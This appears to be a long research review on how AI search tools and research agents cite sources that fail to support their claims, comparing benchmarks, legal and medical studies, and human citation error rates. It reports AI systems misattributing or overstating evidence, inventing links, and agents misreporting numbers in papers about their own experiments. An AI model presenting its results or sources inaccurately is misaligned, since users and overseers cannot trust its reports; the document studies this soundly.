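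The researchers also asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous. On average, the pages cited in both answers made up 16% of all the pages cited in either for Google, and 31% for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, about three would be shared for Google and five for Perplexity. An ordinary search engine might also return different pages for opposite questions, but the researchers did not make that comparison. They also did not test what patients came to believe, so their claim about patients' impressions is plausible but unproven.

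Some of the examples are not accurate extracts. In one citation distortion, an answer stated that antibiotics "can slightly increase the risk" of colon cancer, when the research had found only an association.

Their example about breast cancer surgery fits the argument better. An answer stated that many patients choose to have both breasts removed for personal reasons, such as preventing the cancer from returning. The cited source reported this but also explained that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer's sentence passes the "According to *P*" test, so checking whether the source supports it would not reveal the omission.

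One objection is that users should get what they ask for, since someone asking about complications may already know the benefits. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for health information that confirms what they already believe, and that one-sided answers could reinforce this.

### Which human habits models share

Scholars often copy references from other papers. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on how misprints spread, that 70–90% of citations in physics are copied from other papers' reference lists. Someone who repeats a misprint has copied the reference but may still have read the paper. Hirsch and colleagues observed something similar in research agents, where one agent passed on another's claim and citations without opening the sources. There seems to be no comparable estimate for agents.

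Scholars also rely on reviews, and about 5% of quotations in medical journals are secondary. Models can do the same if a search returns a review, and a deep research agent may add its own layers of summary. But Chen and colleagues measured the telephone effect in scholarly papers, so their finding is not evidence of how much accuracy models lose by relying on reviews.

People also tend to forget evidence that contradicts their views. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher describes regularly citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in language disorders. For a year or two, the researcher failed to mention a fourth study with very different results, despite having worked with its authors. Greenberg suggests that scholars also have an incentive to repeat accepted claims, because doing so can help them publish and win grants.

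None of these studies shows a model citing selectively to defend a view of its own. Wong and colleagues' results do suggest that models can adopt the assumptions in a user's question, which can make an answer just as one-sided. No review in Greenberg's network mentioned the contrary data, and he suspected that many scholars relied on reviews and so never knew the data existed. A grounded model that retrieved only those reviews would also miss the data.

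## How often grounded systems cite unsupporting sources, and how people compare

Estimates of how often grounded systems cite sources that do not support their claims range from about 6% of citations to more than 75%. The studies test different systems and use different rules for which sentences a citation covers, how much support is enough and how to count a page that cannot be opened. Few studies have judged people and AI systems by the same rule. In a blinded comparison from 2024, an AI system's citations failed to support their claims about half as often as Wikipedia's did.

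### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC published their test of 14 models in May 2026. Each model had to search the web to answer research questions and write reports with citations in a set format. An ordinary program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also paired it with the uncited sentences before it, because models often use one reference for several related claims.

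The researchers then checked the link, the topic and the support for the facts, using a language model to judge the last two. The model read at most 5,000 characters of each page to judge the topic. The table lists the models by support score. The second column shows the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations. Asterisks mark open models.

| Model | Cited reports | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
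|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large* | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
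| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick* | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B* | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39–77% of the time. Of 100 citations by GPT-5.4, nearly all would open, about 94 would lead to a page on the right topic, and about 48 would support the facts. A reader who only glanced at the linked pages would miss most of the citations that don't support the facts.

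Newer versions sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each model may have answered only 30 questions. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but a success rate of 83.3% is impossible with 130 questions and matches 25 out of 30. All 14 success rates fit 30 questions per model. If that was the number used, Pixtral Large's scores come from only five reports.

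The researchers also report that providers whose models cited more tended to have less accurate citations. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had 1,272 cited passages and the lowest support among the commercial models. The researchers suggest that a model drawing on many sources is more likely to mix them up. But they compared only three companies, so other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

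The pairing rule probably lowers all the scores. Suppose a report says: "Many older people sleep badly. Some take pills for it. A half-hour evening walk helped people over 65 fall asleep nine minutes sooner (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019)." The program would pair all three sentences with this imaginary trial. If the trial did not mention pills, the second sentence would fail, although most readers would assume the citation covers only the last sentence.

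### The effect of more searching

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that an agent could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
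| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but reported their contents less accurately. The researchers attribute this to information overload, which would fit the high error rate Hirsch and colleagues found in a component that summarised many documents together.

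The decline was uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower in the main test (54.2%) than at any search depth here, so the choice of questions or settings probably shifts scores by as much as some of the differences between rows. Agents that search more may also write longer reports with more specific facts, which are harder to support. The experiment does not separate this effect from overload.

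### Tests with higher scores

Older systems did much better on *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. The cited pages supported 78–90% of the statements by four deep research agents. For twelve models with search tools, the share ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

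A language model extracted each statement and its cited URL, merged duplicates, and judged whether the page contained enough evidence for the statement. In a check of 100 statement-URL pairs, the model agreed with human judges on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of the rest.

Du and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each report and then averaged the results:

Accuracy of a report = supported statements / all cited statements, or 0 if the report cites nothing

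This average can differ from the overall share of supported citations. If one report supports 80 of its 100 citations and another supports both of its two, the average is 90%, but 80% of the 102 citations are supported. A report without citations lowers the average, even though it contains no unsupported citations.

A report with a high accuracy score can also contain many errors. Gemini's agent averaged 111 supported statements per report with an accuracy of 81%, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. GPT-4o with search averaged about five supported statements and fewer than one unsupported.

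Two other benchmarks tested some of the same products. *ReportBench* (2025) had agents write academic surveys and measured how often cited statements matched their sources. *ResearcherBench* (2025) used questions about current research and reported a "faithfulness" score for whether the cited sources support the claims.

| Agent | Du and colleagues | *ReportBench* | *ResearcherBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
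| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 79% | 84% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81% | 73% | 86% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | – | 85% |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 84% | – | 80% |

The scores are fairly close, and OpenAI's agent beat Gemini's on one test but lost on the other two. None of the three measures penalises a claim for having no citation, as long as the report cites something, so a system could raise its accuracy by citing only its safest claims. *ResearcherBench* accounts for uncited claims in a separate "groundedness" score, which was only 34% for OpenAI's agent and 59% for Gemini's because much of what they wrote had no citation.

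Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so it is surprising that they found much less support than Du and colleagues did. Broken links explain little of the gap because at most 6% of the commercial models' links failed. However, the two studies tested different agents, and Du and colleagues let a model decide which statements belonged to a link, while Onweller and colleagues applied a fixed rule. The gap is therefore poor evidence that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026.

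Where a model places its citations can also affect its measured failure rate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked chatbots' claims against all the pages that a search had returned. Support was most often in the page cited for the claim (30–46%), but many claims were supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by one that the chatbot never cited. A test that checks only the attached citation counts all of these claims as failures.

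Partial support is another source of disagreement. Onweller and colleagues allow only a yes or a no, so a page that supports half of a sentence should fail. *CompareDR*, a benchmark from November 2026, has a "partial" verdict for such cases. It also has a verdict for insufficient material, so that a page the researchers could not obtain does not count as contradicting the claim.

### A score for citing the right documents

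In *DRACO* (2026), the best system scored 64.6% for "citation quality", which mainly measures whether a report cites the right primary sources. The score is therefore not comparable with the support rates from the other tests. DRACO's experts wrote a list of criteria for each of 100 tasks, including about five on citations. One task, on industrial automation in Saudi Arabia, asks for policy measures from the government's official planning documents. A report that accurately cited a newspaper article about those measures could lose points.

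The criteria also have different weights. Good features earn points and faults lose them:

Score = points earned, minus penalties / all the points available for good features

The score cannot fall below zero. For example, a task might award 10 points for each of three required documents and deduct 10 for a particular fault. A report that cites two of the documents and has the fault scores (20 − 10) / 30, or 33%, although it met two of the four criteria. Without weights, the best system scored 75.1% for citation quality.

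Perplexity built DRACO, and its own agent came first. But the company chose requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and experts revised any task on which its agent scored above 90%, which should have worked against the agent. The choice of automated judge mattered more. The winning agent's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. It came first with all three judges, so DRACO is more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how often they fail.

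### Newer models

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested several successors to models in these tests in October 2026, including two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They measured "smoothing", which means drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole allows.

In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. Human ratings in a cited paper supported this, but a table in the same paper showed the favoured system scoring below its rival on another test. Because the source was real and partly supported the conclusion, someone checking only that citation could easily have accepted it.

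To detect such cases, a model first extracts the main conclusions from a report. One agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The system groups the evidence by topic, and a model scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues call a score of 3 or more "material" and a score of 4 or more "severe". The table shows their results on ResearcherBench, the largest of their four question sets.

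| System | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

These figures show that overstatement remains common in newer models, at least when other models are the judges. They don't measure the share of citations that are unsupported, and nobody has given older models the same test, so the figures can't show whether citations have improved.

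These results are also some evidence against a general overload effect, in which more searching makes citations worse. Within any one system, the number of documents cited had almost no correlation with smoothing (0.03). Systems that cited more documents did tend to smooth more (0.37), but much of that pattern is due to Gemini's agent, which cited the most documents and had the worst scores. Singha Roy and colleagues, unlike Onweller and colleagues, did not limit how much the agents could search, so the evidence is less direct.

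Systems might smooth less if they read their sources more carefully. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and the researchers think such limited reading contributes to smoothing. But Luna smoothed less than most of the other systems, so the connection is not simple.

Newer models have become very good at quoting their sources. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 backed 97.9% of its clinical claims with a word-for-word quotation, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for all of its claims. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34.4%. An exact quotation may still fail to support the claim, so these percentages don't measure how often the sources support the claims. A quotation does save the reader from searching the page for the relevant passage.

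### Google's AI Overviews

Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. According to the newspaper's report, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not completely support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

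Multiplying these percentages gives the outcome of all the searches:

| Answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with full support in the linked pages | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, without full support | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Users were more likely to get a correct answer in February but less likely to get one they could fully check by following the links. An overview could also link to the right page and still be wrong. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma, but answered that there was no record of his joining.

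In another case, Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook post that did not mention the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Across the 5,380 sources Oumi recorded, Facebook was the second most cited and Reddit the fourth.

Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi had taken its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that Google said contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and designed the test for models without internet access.

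These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to all Google searches. They explain less of the change between October and February, since Oumi used the same benchmark both times. Errors in SimpleQA's answers also affect the accuracy figures more directly than the check for support, which compares an overview with the linked pages. A more serious problem for that check is that Oumi ran it with its own AI model, HallOumi, which can make mistakes. If Gemini 3 wrote longer or more detailed overviews, each one would also have contained more claims that needed support from the links.

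Oumi judged whole answers, which gives a higher failure rate than judging individual statements. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of ten-statement answers will be fully supported. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

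### Why the medical average is not a fair comparison

People wrote nearly all the quotations behind the 16.9% error rate in medical journals. Set against that figure, GPT-5.4's 52% failure rate looks three times as bad, but much of the difference could come from the way researchers count. Consider 100 imaginary pairs of sentences and citations from a single text:

- In 70, the source fully supports the sentence.
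- In 12, it supports part of the sentence.
- In 7, it does not support the sentence at all.
- In 6, nobody can open the source.
- In 5, the sentence has no citation of its own, and the pairing rule assigns it one from later in the passage that does not support it.

| Rule | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair must have full support | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Medical rule, all errors | 19 of 89 | 21% |
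| Medical rule, major errors only | 7 of 89 | 8% |

The medical rule excludes the six sources that nobody could open and the five sentences without their own citations. It counts the 12 cases of partial support as minor errors, but a lenient rater might accept some of them, which would lower the total further. The 16.9% also includes some secondary quotations, which most tests of AI systems would accept.

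Other differences would remain even if researchers counted citation errors in the same way. People writing a medical paper choose a subject they know, may work on the text for months, and have to satisfy reviewers. An agent gets a difficult question from someone else and answers it in minutes. Raters checking a medical paper can read each cited paper in full, while an automated judge may see only part of a web page. A fair comparison needs people and models to do the same task, with the same raters checking both.

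### People and models under one rule

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a comparison. The researchers work for FutureHouse, the non-profit that built WikiCrow, the system they tested. WikiCrow searches scientific papers and writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes.

The researchers had WikiCrow write articles on 240 genes that already had Wikipedia articles, excluding genes whose Wikipedia articles were very short. They sampled 375 statements from the two sets of articles, shuffled them and gave them to experts, who did not know whether each statement came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia. The experts discarded some statements as invalid and graded the remaining 340.

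| Grade | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Without the uncited statements, the failure rates are 13.9% for WikiCrow and 28.8% for Wikipedia. The 11-point gap in the table is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0075), but its size is uncertain, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 20 points.

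Among the unsupported statements, Skarlinski and colleagues found "reasoning issues" in 12 of WikiCrow's and 26 of Wikipedia's, meaning that the statement contradicted the cited sources, went beyond them, or had no support in any of them. The gap was smaller for "attribution issues" (10 and 16), where another source in the article probably supported the statement or the cited source was too broad. WikiCrow's advantage therefore came mainly from reporting its sources more accurately, rather than from placing citations correctly.

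The study compares one specialised system with volunteers, several of whom may have edited the same sentence at different times, so it does not show that WikiCrow cites better than a biologist writing a review article. Genes are also unusually well documented, and Wikipedia's citations on other topics may be better or worse.

In a separate test, the researchers compared the underlying system, PaperQA2, with nine specialists who had a doctorate in biology or a related science or were studying for one. The questions had answers that were hard to find within individual papers. The specialists had about a week, could use any online tools and were paid for correct answers. Of the questions each answered, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the specialists 73.8%. When unanswered questions were included, the two were about equal (66.0% and 67.7%). The test measured how well they found answers, not whether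 their citations supported what they wrote.

Later benchmarks have mostly used human writing as a standard without testing it. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), for example, collects recent Wikipedia articles that passed the site's "Good Article" review and judges deep research agents by the same criteria. This can measure how close the agents come to good human articles, but not how often the citations in those articles fail to support the text.

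*Mind2Web 2* (2025) scored answers from people and ten AI systems by the same rules. The tasks required long searches on live websites, such as finding several pieces of furniture that met a list of requirements. Seven people worked on 30 of the tasks, with three attempting each. On average, they completed 79% of a task and got everything right 54% of the time. The best AI system, OpenAI Deep Research, completed 54% and got everything right 28% of the time, but took less than half as long. The system was scored on 120 tasks and the people on 30 of those, so the gap is approximate.

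A piece of furniture counts toward the score only if it meets every requirement and the cited pages confirm the details. Someone who finds the right wardrobe but links to the wrong page gets no credit, just like someone who finds the wrong one. The human lead could therefore come from better answers, better citations or both.

The researchers also examined the mistakes in the 30 tasks by hand. People most often erred by overlooking a requirement. One participant, for example, listed the University of Waterloo in Canada as an American institution. People also sometimes misreported what a page said, usually through carelessness when they had a lot to read. Several AI systems did the same, and some also gave invented or expired links. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, once found the right page about a fellowship but gave an address that differed from the real one by a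 few words.

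## Whether fabrication turns into misattribution

Retrieval removes most invented sources, but many of the real sources that grounded models cite don't support the models' claims. This doesn't show that fabrication has turned into misattribution, because retrieval might remove the inventions and leave the model's other mistakes unchanged. To find out, researchers have to compare similar systems with and without retrieval and decide what to count.

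### Three meanings of the claim

The idea that grounding turns fabrication into misattribution can mean three things, where "misattribution" loosely covers any unsupported citation:

- **Share of errors:** unsupported citations make up more of the bad citations.
- **Rate per claim:** a reader meets more unsupported citations in every 100 claims.
- **Rate among real sources:** when the model cites a real source, that source is more likely to let the claim down.

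Suppose a closed-book model and a grounded model each make 100 claims with one citation per claim.

| | Closed-book | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 40 | 1 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | 15 | 24 |
| Real source that supports the claim | 45 | 75 |
| Unsupported citations as a share of errors | 15 of 55 (27%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Unsupported citations per claim | 15 of 100 (15%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
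| Unsupported citations among real sources | 15 of 60 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |

In this invented case, grounding more than halves the number of bad citations, from 55 to 25. Unsupported citations make up a much larger share of the errors because there are far fewer fabrications. That share would have risen even if grounding had also cut unsupported citations to 5, since they would still be 5 of the remaining 6 errors (83%).

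The rate per claim depends on how often the model cites a real source and how often those sources fail:

Rate per claim = share of claims with a real source × rate among real sources

The share of claims citing a real source that doesn't support them is 0.60 × 25% = 15% for the closed-book model and 0.99 × 24% = 24% for the grounded model. The grounded model's share is higher because it cites many more real sources, while reporting them about as accurately. To match the closed-book model's 15%, it would have to lower its error rate among real sources from 24% to about 15%.

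Readers who check nothing are much better off with the grounded model. But if they look up every reference and discard the invented ones, they face nearly the same risk with either model, because about a quarter of each model's remaining citations are unsupported.

The totals also don't show what happened to any particular claim. Even if both models made the same 100 claims, all 24 unsupported citations in the grounded column could have replaced fabrications. It is equally possible that none did, in which case 39 of the 40 claims with invented sources gained a sound citation and 9 other claims lost theirs. Only the first outcome fits the idea that one error turns into another.

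### GPT-4 with and without search

In January 2024, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*) put 1,200 medical questions to five systems, including GPT-4 both with Bing search and without web access. The questions came from pages on the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

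Their method, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to split each answer into statements and compare every statement with every page the answer links to. A statement counts as supported if any linked page supports it, wherever the link appears in the answer. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time.

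| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Links that opened | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| Working links that supported no statement in the answer | 43.6% | 4.1% |
| Statements with support | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Answers with support for every statement | 22.7% | 54.3% |

Of every 100 links that GPT-4 gave without search, about 31 did not open, 30 opened but supported no statements, and 39 supported at least one. With search, about 1 did not open, 4 opened but supported no statements, and 95 supported at least one. A web archive had copies of only 3.5% of the broken no-search links that the researchers looked up, so GPT-4 probably invented nearly all the broken links it gave without search.

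Counted by link, unsupported citations grew with search from about half of the errors to 84%. But they fell from 30% to 4% of all links, and from 44% to 4% of working links. Search therefore reduced both kinds of error, and only the share of errors changed as it would if fabrication turned into misattribution.

The other three models, all without search, did worse than GPT-4, with 65% to 68% of their working links supporting nothing in the answer. Models evidently misattribute often, even without search. One likely reason is that a guessed address sometimes opens a real page on another subject. That link would count as a misattribution, although the model guessed it just as it guesses addresses that don't exist.

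However, counting links makes search look better than it is. A link passes if it supports a single statement, and answers with search contained more statements (6.2 on average, compared with 4.2 without), so each link had more chances to pass. Even with search, 31% of statements had no support, compared with 58% without it, though the 58% includes statements whose only sources were invented.

The rate per claim probably still fell. Answers without search had about two working links on average, so most of their unsupported statements probably appeared beside at least one real page. In addition, GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. If those answers made as many statements each as the others, and all those statements counted as unsupported, they would account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points. Only about 13% of the statements in answers with sources would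 then lack support.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than search. One ran as a consumer product and the other through a programming interface, and Wu and colleagues had to change the prompt to make the consumer version search. With search, the share of answers with full support also varied by type of question, from close to 80% for the Mayo Clinic questions to only around 30% for the Reddit questions.

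Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes two of the remaining failures. In one, GPT-4 with search generated the claim that the criteria for diagnosing gambling addiction apply equally to all groups of people, but the page it cited had the opposite conclusion. This is a distortion, because the page was about the same question. In the other, it generated a recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, and cited a page that discussed only biphasic ones. This is a misattribution, because the page was about a different device.

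### Legal research tools and GPT-4

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval between March and May 2024. They registered the questions beforehand, so they could not select the ones that made the tools fail. The questions included bar exam problems, questions about recent changes in the law, and questions based on a false premise. The researchers scored the answers by hand, and another rater agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 (kappa = 0.77).

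| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, but part of the tools' advantage came from giving fewer complete answers. An incomplete answer is a refusal or a correct answer without citations. Excluding those, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI and just under half for both Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues conclude that direct answers from the latter two were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

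The comparison with Westlaw's tool is the closest to a paired test, because that tool appears to run on GPT-4. However, the researchers told GPT-4, but not the legal tools, to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it fabricate more.

Their hallucination rate combines false answers with correct but "misgrounded" ones, so it cannot show how either the share of errors or the rate among real sources changed. In their results, retrieval reduced the total but left many errors that involve real law.

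One answer from Lexis+ AI comes close to showing a fabrication turn into a misattribution. The researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. A model without retrieval could only have declined to answer or fabricated an answer. Lexis+ AI named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

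Other answers misrepresented cases that were relevant. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as a Supreme Court holding that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan recovers part of the money. The court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

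It also isn't always clear whether an error is a fabrication. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. By the definitions used here, this is a misattribution because the rules are real. But a lawyer looking for the paragraph would find nothing, just as with an invented case. The tool seems to have taken the statement from a 1996 bankruptcy decision it had retrieved.

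Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they could often suggest a cause for a hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the documents (61%). Depending on the tool, 23–38% of hallucinated answers relied on a source that did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court had overruled it.

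Court records are a poor guide to whether invented cases are more common than misrepresented ones. Courts have disciplined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, including in a widely reported New York case in 2023. But invented cases are easier to expose, so the records would probably contain more of them even if lawyers made both errors equally often.

### Newer systems

Both comparisons used models from early 2024. In the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues tested much newer tools, asking several to search for articles on the Spanish plume and three to write reviews of the 102 articles already collected. The tools named only real articles in the scored searches and the reviews. One NotebookLM search, which the researchers did not score because it had used their own dataset, reported a nonexistent article with an identifier belonging to an unrelated paper.

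The remaining errors were subtler. Two of the search reports listed real articles under the wrong titles. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of the 101 quotations it supplied for a database of the articles. When the researchers asked about areas of agreement in the literature, all three tools overstated the agreement, and one reported "absolute consensus". The researchers had instructed the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

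Almost none of the errors in this test were fabrications, as the share-of-errors reading predicts. But Al Kalbani and colleagues did not run the same models without the articles, so the test cannot show whether supplying them made unsupported claims more common. In the study of Google's AI Overviews, correct answers became more frequent but were less often fully supported. That study has a similar limit because it compared two grounded systems.

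### Wikipedia articles that a detector flagged

Wiki Education, a non-profit whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, looked for both errors in published text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its review of what it learned in 2025, examined 178 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. Only about 12 articles (7%) had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they contained citations that did not support the text.

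Articles that failed verification therefore outnumbered those with fake sources by almost ten to one. There are three objections to treating this as an effect of grounding:

- A detector chose the articles. It may have missed AI-written articles of another kind and flagged some that people wrote.
- There was no control group of articles written without AI.
- Nobody knows how many of the writers used a chatbot that could search.

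The missing control group is a serious problem because Wikipedia articles written by people also contain many statements that their cited sources don't support. In the blinded comparison of articles about genes, 28.8% of Wikipedia's cited statements lacked support. At that rate, an article with ten cited statements would almost certainly contain at least one unsupported statement. If one was enough to fail an article in Wiki Education's review, ordinary articles might have done no better than the flagged ones.

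We don't know who used search, so another explanation is possible. Writers may have asked a closed-book chatbot for an article, clicked on its references and deleted those that led nowhere. This would remove most of the fabrications and leave the misattributions, the same pattern retrieval would produce. The low rate of fake sources fits either explanation, since closed-book models often invent far more than 7% of their references.

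The review doesn't show what caused the pattern, but it is still useful to anyone who checks AI-written articles. Checking articles like these only for fake sources would miss most of the articles with bad citations.

### Numbers in papers written by agents

A number can also have the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents had invented results or misreported real ones in papers about their own experiments. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

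In October 2026 they reported tracing 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result in the agent's files. They labelled 47 "wrong source", because the value appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 "not found".

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were therefore attributed to the wrong source. The sample contained too many numbers that an automated checker had already approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed closely (kappa = 0.89).

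Many of the errors look like mix-ups. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in its files this value was for the baseline method. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. One reported 1.57 as a multiplier, but the only matching number was a step's duration in a log.

As the last example suggests, the count of 47 cannot by itself separate misattribution from fabrication, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented value would usually match one by chance. When the researchers tested values they had deliberately made wrong, 88% appeared somewhere in the files. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 might still have matched something and been labelled "wrong source". The recognisable mix-ups are better evidence of misattribution, because a chance match would rarely turn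 out to be the same measurement for the baseline method.

For the same reason, checking that a number is present in the files is almost useless. Such a check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, along with the surrounding words or the table's labels.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same value.
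3. It scores how well the words around each entry match the words around the number.
4. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are slightly different values in the same context.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score in the third step is

Score = words in common / (√(all distinct words) × √(words around the number in the paper))

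If a number has nine words around it, an entry has four, and the two share three words, there are ten distinct words. The score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32, well above the threshold. For the reported value 0.4583, the decoys would run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If 0.4575 matched some entry equally well, the match for 0.4583 could be a coincidence, and the checker would not certify it.

The two tests catch different errors. Comparing the words raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%, so it mainly catches real values in the wrong place. Adding the decoys did not raise that share further, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys would therefore matter most if an agent did invent its results.

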